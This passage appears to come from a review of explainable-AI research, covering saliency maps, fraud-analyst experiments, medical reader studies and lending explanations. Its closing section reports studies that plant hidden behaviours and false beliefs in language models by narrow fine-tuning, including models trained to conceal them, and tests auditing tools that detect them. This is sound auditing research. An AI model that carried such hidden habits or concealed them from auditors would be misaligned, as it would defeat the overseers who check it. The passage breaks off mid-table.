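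However, the three scores measure how well a map overlaps a box that a person drew around the object. They reflect what people expect to see, so the low correlations are weak evidence about accuracy. More relevantly, the study showed one group maps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a photo without consulting the classifier. On ImageNet photos, this group judged 72.1% of the labels correctly, compared with 72.6% for people who saw GradCAM maps and 72.4% for people who saw only the confidence score. People who saw three similar photos from the training data did better (76.1%). *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, also found that other kinds of explanation usually did better than saliency maps.

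*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used real accuracy measures and a larger sample of 1,150 people. Participants studied photos with the model's labels and one kind of map, then predicted its labels for new photos. The researchers divided these participants' accuracy by that of people who had trained without maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped.

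| Images | Six attribution methods | Map that ignores the model |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, where the model relied on the background | 1.06 to 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Leaves that non-experts struggle to tell apart | 1.05 to 1.13 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet photos, half of them misclassified | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.94 |

The maps helped on the first two sets, but none of the accuracy measures predicted which methods would help or when. The maps' visual complexity better predicted where they failed. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, GradCAM and Guided Backprop in a study of 166 people. No method ranked best on all three of users' ratings, users' performance and computed scores.

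Baer and colleagues explain why such studies could not settle the question. Methods that differ in accuracy also differ in how their maps look. GradCAM produces a coarse blob and Guided Backprop produces a crisp outline, so if people do better with one method, its maps may just be easier to read. The methods also often had similar accuracy scores, so users had little extra accuracy to benefit from. And people can recognise a dog in a photo without the map, so an inaccurate map may do no harm.

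*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper on TCAV, tested whether 50 people could tell from saliency maps which of two concepts mattered more to a model. The researchers roughly knew the right answer for each model. Participants were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This doesn't show whether the maps were inaccurate or people misread accurate ones. To find out, researchers have to control how accurate the explanations are.

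### An experiment that sets accuracy directly

Baer and colleagues did this with 200 people and a simulated AI. Participants saw wiggly curves, each 200 points long. The researchers had added a peak to half of the curves and a valley to the other half, each 30 points wide and in a random place. The simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The rest of each curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heat map to know which one determined the class. The map showed only where to look, so people still had to work out what distinguished the classes.

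To make an explanation less accurate, the researchers slid the highlighted region sideways. At 70% accuracy, the highlight missed 9 of the 30 relevant points and covered 9 irrelevant ones. The maps otherwise looked alike in all four groups. Participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 curves, seeing the answer after each one, and then 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

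| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions in the test | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy matters, at least when explanations lose a lot of it. People did significantly worse at 70% and 55% accuracy than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. People scored 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers used 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20, as their benchmark for a drop that matters, and they couldn't rule out a drop that large.

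Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and Baer and colleagues think this points to a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that people at 54.4% had almost no room to get worse, since guessing gives 50%.

The poor results at 70% are also a little surprising, because the highlight still covered most of the peak or valley. People in that group may never have learned the rule, since only the group with fully accurate maps did reliably better than chance during training. The experiment used the same kind of map in training and in the test, so it can't show whether people who already knew the rule would cope with a slightly misplaced highlight. It also had no group without explanations, so it's unclear whether the less accurate maps were merely useless or drew people's attention away from the right place.

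In the 100% group, whose explanations were perfect, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the test right, but many of the others stayed near chance. Some people seem to have had trouble with the format itself. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting and didn't mention the curve underneath.

Some people also predicted the model's output well but couldn't name the pattern it relied on. Of the 23 people who did well with perfect explanations, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. The last 11 may have learned to match shapes without being able to describe them, since a pattern in an abstract curve is hard to put into words. But a developer who wants users to know what a model relies on shouldn't assume they know it just because they can predict its output.

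Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to how well they understood the AI. When explanations were fully accurate, 59% agreed that they understood how it worked, but 40% still agreed at 70% accuracy and 37% at 55%. Ratings correlated with performance only in the group with fully accurate explanations (0.28 to 0.43), and even there mainly among people who predicted well, so the ratings were little help in identifying people who had misunderstood the AI.

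### Explanations that are plainly wrong

Other researchers have compared right explanations with wrong ones in tasks where people make their own decisions. In these studies, "wrong" usually means wrong about the subject rather than about the model.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), 136 people tried to identify birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The AI identified half of the birds correctly. The explanation was either a short description or three similar photos, and it counted as wrong if it didn't fit the species the AI had named. Non-experts correctly identified about 49% of the birds when the explanation was right, but 37% or 43% when it was wrong, depending on the type of explanation.

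The results for photos show how this happened. When non-experts had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 91% of the time if the photos matched that answer and 65% if they didn't. Mismatched photos also helped experts avoid the AI's mistakes. When experts had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time with mismatched photos and only 29% with matching ones. Seeing a mix of species presumably made them doubt the AI's answer.

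That warning may have been accurate. A program had chosen the photos by comparing image features, so a mixture of species could be a fair sign that the AI couldn't tell them apart. The study defined these explanations as wrong, but they may have described the model quite well.

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to sort photos of buildings into three architectural styles with the help of GPT-4o's answers and written explanations. The answers were always right, but some of the explanations were wrong. The wrong explanations mentioned things that were visible in the photo but described the features of another style. Afterwards, everyone sorted more buildings without help.

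| Help | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While the AI was helping, people did significantly better with right explanations than with wrong ones. But wrong explanations were not significantly worse than no explanation, so the difference reflects the benefit of right explanations as much as the harm of wrong ones. According to the abstract, wrong explanations also impaired people's ability to do the task later, but the evidence for that is weaker. The later gap between right and wrong explanations was not significant (p = .085), and people who had seen wrong explanations still did better than people who had received no help. But their descriptions of the three styles were significantly worse than those of people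 who had seen only the AI's answers.

In this study, wrong explanations could do harm during the task only by making people reject good advice. But the main worry about fluent text is that a convincing explanation will make people accept a bad answer.

### Fluent text

Cohen and colleagues measured how often people recovered from an AI's errors, meaning that they rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one. In their second experiment with visual puzzles, people recovered in 16.2% of cases when a language model explained the answer in prose, and in 37.5% when they saw the probability the AI gave to each option. A test for any difference in recovery among the four kinds of AI help gave p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold, and in the revised paper Cohen and colleagues are cautious about treating the gap as evidence that fluent text hides errors.

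The percentages come from small samples. With 20 people per condition and four wrong answers each, the comparison is between 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. These are the lowest and highest of the four rates, and comparing only the extremes exaggerates the difference. The prose and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so people may have faced different errors. In the group's first puzzle study, people were right on 33.67% of the puzzles that the AI got wrong, both before and after they saw the explanation.

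On law-school questions, prose seemed to help people catch errors. They caught errors in 47.5% of cases with a language model's explanations, 35.0% with probabilities and 27.5% with only the answer. With the explanations, they also followed right answers more often. The paper reports a significant difference in how often people caught errors, but gives the same test statistics for overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. The higher overall accuracy with prose is the firmer result. Prose may have helped because a reader can check a written argument against a written question more easily than against a visual pattern.

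The revised paper therefore supports the claim that prose is more useful for some tasks than for others. It doesn't show that prose stops people from noticing errors, but the study was small and could easily have missed a real effect.

Other studies suggest that explanations can make people trust an AI too much. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, people who screened entries to a social-impact competition made better decisions with an AI's recommendations alone. Adding a written explanation made them follow the advice more often but didn't improve their decisions. DHInsights describes a diagnosis study in which wrong AI answers lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6% without an explanation and by 21.1% with one from a language model. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations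 made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Explanations don't always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were about as confident in their decisions with either of two kinds of explanation (5.78 and 5.70 out of 7) as with none (5.78). None of these experiments varied how accurately the text described the model, so they show how fluent explanations affect reliance but not whether more accurate ones would help people more.

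### An experiment for one particular use

Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's accuracy and the explanation's accuracy separately. In their own study the simulated AI was always right, so an accurate explanation of the AI was also right about the task. In practice, a model may follow a bad rule, which an accurate explanation would then describe. Users might notice the problem and reject the answer, or they might accept the rule as a good reason.

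The online retailer could test this by training a copy of its fraud model that has to rely on known features. It could then show groups of analysts lists of six reasons in the usual layout, with six, five or four of them true, and show another group only the score. Each group would need to review some payments that the model scores correctly and some that it scores wrongly, including some where it relies on a planted false cue. The retailer would measure the money lost through wrong decisions and report the results separately for right and wrong scores.

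The retailer would also need to run its real explanation tools on the same copy and count how many of their reasons are true, to find out which of the tested levels they reach. If one tool gets five reasons right and another gets four, and analysts do equally well with either kind of list, the retailer has no reason to pay more for the first. If analysts do no better with six true reasons than with only the score, a more accurate tool won't help them.

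Such an experiment needs many people. If scores varied as much as Baer and colleagues found, confirming a difference of 6.6 points would take about 160 people per group, and a difference of 3 points would take about 770 per group. Their study had 51 per group. A retailer with a handful of analysts would have to show every analyst all the versions, or first run the test on a larger group of people doing a simplified task.

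## Do results from simplified studies hold in fraud review, medicine and lending?

The online retailer's fraud analysts took part in two experiments on explanations. The second used a different fraud rate, measured success differently and gave the analysts different choices, and its results differed from those of the first.

### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues gave three analysts 1,300 past payments that the model was unsure about. The analysts saw only the order details for 200 payments, and the order details and risk score for another 200. For the remaining 900, they also saw a list of reasons from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, with 300 payments for each tool. Half of the payments were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or reject each one.

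The analysts were most accurate without the model. They were right on 62.0% of payments with the order details alone, but on 51.0%, about what guessing would give, when they also saw the model's score. With explanations added, they were right on 56.5% to 59.7%. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this as a statistically significant gain from explanations, but the original study by Jesus's group found no significant difference between any explanation tool and the score alone. Jesus's group had planned the sample to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 5 to 9 points.

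In the later study, the same three analysts reviewed payments they had not seen before, 500 in each condition. Fraud made up 15% of the payments, as in the retailer's real review queue. The analysts could escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. In two placebo conditions, they saw either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

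Accuracy was much higher this time, mostly because a smaller share of the payments was fraudulent. In 2021, the analysts who saw only the order details caught 35.9% of frauds and correctly approved 84.3% of legitimate payments. At the same rates, their accuracy on a queue with 15% fraud would have been 0.15 × 35.9 + 0.85 × 84.3, or 77.0%. The middle column of the table shows the same calculation for the other conditions.

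| What the analysts saw | Accuracy in 2021, about half fraud | The 2021 results recalculated for 15% fraud | Accuracy in the later study, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

Four of the five recalculated figures are within three points of the later results. The exception is the condition with the score and no explanation, where accuracy was ten points higher in the later study. So the main change was in the baseline. In 2021 the score lowered accuracy and the explanations seemed to restore it, but in the later study the score did not lower accuracy.

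The poor 2021 baseline may have been partly due to chance. When Jesus's group gave the analysts a very small set of the same payments to review, they agreed with each other no more often than chance once they had the score. The recalculation also assumes that the analysts would have caught the same share of frauds if fraud had been rarer, but they may review differently when they notice how common it is. Still, the recalculation shows that the 2021 ranking depended on the artificial fraud rate. At 15% fraud, the condition without the model would have fallen from first place to fourth.

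### Counting money instead of errors

Accuracy is a poor measure for this job. An analyst who approved every payment in the real queue would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts managed in any condition, and would let every fraud through. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

PDR = Σ [FPᵢ × (β + δλ) + FNᵢ × α] × vᵢ / Σ [Lᵢ × (1 + λ) × vᵢ]

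Here vᵢ is the value of payment i in dollars. FPᵢ is 1 if the analyst rejects a legitimate payment, FNᵢ is 1 if the analyst approves a fraudulent one, and Lᵢ is 1 if the payment is legitimate. Otherwise they are 0. The other symbols stand for costs and probabilities, which the researchers estimated from the retailer's data and from conversations with the analysts:

- λ = 3 is the future business a customer brings, as a multiple of the current payment. Customers returned 2.3 times a year on average.
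- β = 0.5 is the chance that a wrongly rejected customer gives up instead of paying another way. The data couldn't settle this, so the researchers treated the two as equally likely.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that the rejection drives the customer away for good.
- α = 3 is the cost of approving a fraud, again as a multiple of the payment. It covers the lost goods, card fees, and the risk of attracting more fraud. The paper prints it as −3, but the formula adds the cost, so the value has to be positive.

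With these values, a legitimate $100 payment is worth up to $400 to the retailer, including future business. Rejecting it costs the retailer $80 (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment amount), while approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300.

Suppose a batch contains eight legitimate payments of $100 each and two fraudulent payments, one of $100 and one of $500. The possible revenue is 8 × $400, or $3,200. Three analysts each make one mistake.

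| The one mistake | Accuracy | Revenue lost | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a legitimate $100 payment | 90% | $80 | 2.5% |
| Approves the $100 fraud | 90% | $300 | 9.4% |
| Approves the $500 fraud | 90% | $1,500 | 46.9% |

An analyst who rejected everything would have a PDR of 20%. If fraudulent and legitimate payments were the same size on average, an analyst who approved everything in a queue with 15% fraud would have a PDR of about 13%.

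### What the later fraud study found

The times below include a ten-minute penalty for each payment that an analyst escalated to a senior colleague. The researchers assumed that the senior colleague always decided correctly.

| What the analysts saw | PDR | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
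| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score saved the analysts 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop of 3.7 percentage points in the escalation rate, at ten minutes per escalation. PDR barely changed because the score mostly helped the analysts avoid rejecting legitimate payments, a mistake that costs less than approving fraudulent ones.

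None of the explanation tools significantly changed PDR, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds (p = .01) and TreeInterpreter by about 14 (p = .03). LIME had the highest accuracy in the study but also the highest regret, so choosing a tool by accuracy alone would have led to the worst financial result. But the differences in regret are small enough to be due to chance.

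The analysts caught 49.3% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the real explanations. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, too few to reliably detect a drop of ten points, which would matter to the retailer. The results therefore don't prove that explanations made no difference to the analysts' decisions. They are consistent with anything from no effect to moderate harm, and a large benefit seems unlikely.

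The analysts felt better informed with explanations. They said they were sure of their decision on 24% of payments with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They rated the placebo lists much lower, so they could tell sensible lists from senseless ones, but they made about equally good decisions with either.

### How far the fraud results go

The study had three participants because the retailer has three fraud analysts. The small number is less of a problem for that retailer, because the study included everyone there who would use the tool, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the result to another company. The slowdowns remained when the researchers allowed for differences between the analysts and for the value of each payment.

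The order of the conditions is a harder problem. The analysts first reviewed payments with only the order details, then with the score, and then with the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. People usually get faster with practice, so practice may account for some of the time the score appeared to save. Practice can't explain why the analysts slowed down when explanations were added, but the novelty of the explanations can. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore the explanations by the end, which would explain why they were slower with SHAP than with random features. Mixing the conditions in random order would have avoided this problem, but the analysts would have had to keep switching between screens.

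In interviews after the experiment, one analyst told Amarasinghe and colleagues that nonsensical explanations were easy to ignore and that work went faster without them. Another read every explanation and checked it against the data, but expected to get faster after learning to trust the lists. The researchers suspect that at least some of this checking wouldn't happen on a normal working day. If so, the slowdown would be smaller in practice than in the experiment. The analysts also asked for information missing from the lists, such as how accurate the explanations had been on earlier payments and whether the highlighted features matched their team's usual reasons.

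The payments were also a hard test for this kind of explanation, because a list of reasons may not help much when the model's score is uncertain. The lists might be more useful to someone reviewing payments that the model has confidently rejected.

### Heat maps and biased models in medicine

Medical studies use far more participants than the fraud studies did, and many of them concern heat maps.

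*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested whether saliency maps mark the right place. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and the researchers compared the outlines with maps from seven methods. A separate group of radiologists marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. GradCAM generally did best of the seven, but every method located disease significantly less well than the human benchmark. GradCAM fell furthest short on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, which are also the ones doctors would most want help locating.

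A map that matches the radiologists' outlines poorly may still be accurate, because the model may have used something outside them. Either way, it is a poor map for a doctor who wants help finding a small nodule. A developer checking the model for shortcuts would need to know whether the map was inaccurate or the model had used something outside the outline.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heat maps protect doctors from a bad model. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They randomly assigned the clinicians to see AI predictions with or without heat maps. Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or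 over.

Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The maps reduced the loss by about two points, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The maps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have offset the 11.3-point loss. Adebayo's group similarly found in laboratory work that saliency maps rarely exposed a false cue to people who didn't already suspect it.

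### Two comparisons that reports often mix up

As with the anaesthetists' oxygen warnings, comparing AI plus explanations with no AI can't show what the explanations add, though headline writers often treat it as if it could.

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), 121 participants decided which patients had strep throat, first with a standard clinical rule and then with AI advice. They correctly identified 10% of the infected patients with the rule and about 60% with the AI. Along with the advice, some participants saw which features had contributed to it, some saw similar cases, and some saw only figures on how well the AI performs. All three groups identified between 60% and 62% of the infected patients. The title is accurate about the system as a whole, but the experiment provides no evidence that explanations helped more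 than performance figures.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a report from October, has the same problem. It describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. The trial's design and number of readers match those in a preprint by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*.

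The main figure in the report is an odds ratio of 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who gets 80% of scans right has odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying those odds by 1.84 gives 7.36 to 1, or 88%. However, the figure compares correct, annotated AI advice with no AI, so it combines the effect of the prediction with the effect of the annotations and leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong.

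According to Gaube and colleagues, annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice and improved performance most on difficult scans that showed a bleed. That is better evidence for the annotations than the odds ratio, though the preprint's abstract gives no effect size. Readers also rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than plain advice, but correct annotated advice didn't make them significantly faster than they were without AI.

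In the trial, ignoring good advice also did more harm than following bad advice. The AI's 80% accuracy may partly explain this, because readers had four times as many chances to ignore good advice as to follow bad advice. With a less accurate AI, the difference in harm could shrink or reverse.

### When explanations beat the prediction alone

Several controlled studies make the right comparison, and their results differ by user and by type of explanation. The largest is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in revised form in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photos showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photos, and the AI was right on 10 of them. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and some also saw a GradCAM heat map, similar photos with the same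 diagnosis, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

| What came with the AI's prediction | Change in accuracy, all photos | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photos | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

These results come from the diagnosis study that DHInsights described, and all changes are relative to the participants' accuracy without AI. Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. One would expect this if the explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Dermatologists had rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, participants did better with low-quality written explanations than with low-quality heat maps or photos, so they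 apparently couldn't tell when a written explanation was poor.

The other experiment gave 153 primary care doctors the much harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for a photo of a skin condition. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Unlike the lay people, the doctors gained most when the AI gave its prediction without an explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports the same result from the published version. The doctors also resisted the AI's mistakes better than the lay people, but the tasks were so different that expertise may not be the only reason.

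The AI was right in about 79% of these doctors' cases, but even with its help their first answer was right only about a third of the time, so they had plenty of room to improve. Their top three answers included the right diagnosis about 60% of the time, so they seem to have often listed the AI's suggestion below their own. This is closer to the underreliance Gaube's group found with brain scans than to the lay people's overreliance.

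Other experiments found gains for specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone (p = .013), and the gain was unrelated to their experience. They used predictions with and without explanations in separate phases, so practice or a change in the cases could have affected the comparison. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), annotations on chest X-rays improved the performance of emergency and internal medicine doctors by 5.66% (p = .042). Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not significant (p = .12). These gains are too close to show that the annotations helped one group more than the other.

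Like the brain-scan annotations, the explanations that did well in these two studies point to a feature of the image that a trained person can judge by looking. A doctor can quickly check a circle drawn around a suspected bleed, even if the circle reveals little about how the model works. The lay people who read GPT-4V's text couldn't check it this way because they didn't know what an irregular border on a mole looks like.

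The format of a written explanation can also matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several formats with physicians reading radiology cases. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026), physicians did best when the language model laid out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a more familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

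Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, examined these differences in a study of estimating the age of a pregnancy from scans. Such differences are a reason for caution about very small reader studies. In one, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and then with AI and GradCAM heat maps. The researchers concluded that radiologists follow wrong AI advice more often than the field may want to admit. But the study had only two readers at each level of experience and a fixed order of conditions, so it provides little evidence about what the heat maps added.

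### Reasons for a refused loan

In fraud review and medicine, the person who reads the explanation makes the decision. In lending, the applicant receives the reasons after the lender has decided. Comparing the lender's decisions with and without explanations therefore doesn't measure whether the reasons are useful to the applicant. The reasons have to be true, and they ought to help the applicant spot a mistake, challenge the decision or qualify next time.

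FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, tested the first of these requirements with Stanford researchers in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They applied open-source tools and tools from seven companies to credit models ranging from simple regressions to neural networks. To judge the reasons a tool gave for a credit refusal, they checked whether the features it named were connected to the model's prediction, for instance by changing those features and seeing how the predicted risk of default changed.

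In FinRegLab's tests, some of the tools reliably found features that mattered. None was best for every model and purpose, and the quality of the results depended on how people set them up and used them. These findings are more encouraging than the general impossibility results but don't contradict them, because FinRegLab tested the tools on particular models. The tests also have the weaknesses of other tests that change a model's inputs. Credit features are closely linked, so changing one alone can create an applicant unlike any real one, such as someone with many open accounts and no credit history.

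A true reason may still be of little use to the applicant. As in the savings example, a small improvement in the feature with the largest attribution may not help her. A direct test would give refused applicants reasons from different tools and record how many corrected an error in their file or later qualified for credit. FinRegLab's study was not designed to test this.

The US and EU laws described here require reasons, but none prescribes a test that an explanation method must pass. Regulation B, the US rule requiring accurate principal reasons, remains in force and comes closest to demanding true reasons. A lender that gives false reasons can break it, but nobody has to run a scrambling or deletion test to find out whether they are false. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, which concerned an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated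 credit check. The court held, in a ruling binding across the EU, that data protection law entitles people to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result may be. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions and of the decision's main elements. It covers credit scoring but not fraud detection. The Act set August 2026 as its starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, to as late as December 2027.

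### Why results change outside the laboratory

Whether an explanation helps can depend on how often the AI is wrong. In the mole experiment by Xu and colleagues, adding written explanations to the plain prediction increased its benefit by 4.8 points when the AI was right and its harm by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If people always reacted this way, the explanations would help on average only when the AI was right more than 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%, of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so the explanations helped on average. The same explanations would do harm on average if a model that did well in testing were right only half the time on a new group of patients.

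When people see the AI's answer also matters. In both of Xu's experiments, participants who saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own did worse when the AI was wrong than those who made their own first. This was true of both lay people and doctors. Fraud analysts and many doctors face the same risk because the AI's output is on their screen from the start.

Conditions at work can also remove the benefit of the AI itself. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a hospital that used AI to look for brain bleeds on 9,954 scans during normal practice. The AI did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy or shorten the time to a report. Correct AI advice did help readers in the trial by Gaube's group, which used the same kind of scan, but most of those readers were not radiologists. Hospital radiologists who already catch nearly every bleed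 have less to gain from the AI's predictions, so explaining those predictions can't help them much either.

The fraud analysts described other differences between the experiment and their jobs. In the experiment, they had fewer payments to review in the time available and felt less pressure. At work, managers tell them what to prioritise, which can change with the season, and give them regular feedback, including on specific payments they got wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues think that with such feedback the analysts might learn when an explanation is worth reading. To test this, a researcher would have to give them each tool for a trial period and review their performance with them before starting to measure.

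Even the later fraud study used old payments, so no money depended on the analysts' decisions. The retailer could run a live test by showing explanations on a random half of the payments under review and waiting for customers to dispute the fraudulent ones. It would not learn for certain which rejected payments were legitimate, so it would have to approve a small random share of the payments analysts wanted to reject and accept the losses.

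## Do results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour in a finished language model by training it further (fine-tuning) on texts about one narrow subject. Faults in real models are more likely to come from a long training process that covers many kinds of text. If narrow training makes the subject unusually easy to read in a model's activations, a tool that finds planted behaviours can still miss natural faults.

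### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow training often has this effect. They examined 33 models with planted behaviours. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, others had learned from harmful advice, and one had learned to prefer cats. They ran 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the planted subject through each model and through the same model before fine-tuning. They then averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens and converted it into words. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top words were related to the planted subject.

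The researchers gave an AI agent these words, along with text that the model had written while they steered it with the same difference. After asking the model five questions, the agent identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent without this help did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. All the training texts share a subject, so a model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time, even when the text is about something else. To test this, they cancelled the average difference in three kinds of model as they ran. All three got worse at predicting the planted documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

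As expected, adding ordinary text to the training weakened the traces. Even one ordinary text for every ten planted ones made a large difference. With equal numbers of each, no agent did better on average than naming the broad subject. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially one small Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

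These traces may partly explain why tools that read activations helped on AuditBench only when the target model had learned its behaviour from documents and had been trained less strongly to conceal it.

### One habit, seven training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method matters. They gave models one of three harmless habits: false advice about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. They trained 61 models, based on versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters.

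Six of their seven methods fine-tune a finished model on example conversations, invented documents or preference pairs, which train the model to favour one answer over another. Each kind of data is used either alone or with an equal amount of ordinary data. The seventh method, integrated training, is closer to how a real habit might arise. The researchers repeated a whole stage of OLMo's original training, which used about 378,000 preference pairs, but changed or added under 2.5% of the pairs to favour the habit.

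They also adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. A model that mentions submarines in 80% of its military answers gives an investigator more to find than one that does so in 20%. Without matching, researchers can't tell whether a tool did better because of the training method or because the habit was stronger. AuditBench varied its training methods but did not match its models in this way.

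Large differences remained after matching. For the submarine models based on OLMo, the last column below gives the share of the logit lens's probability that fell on words related to the habit. The lens was applied to the difference between each model and its original.

| Training method | Military answers that mention submarines | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
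| Preference pairs, mixed with ordinary data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed with ordinary data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 68.7% |

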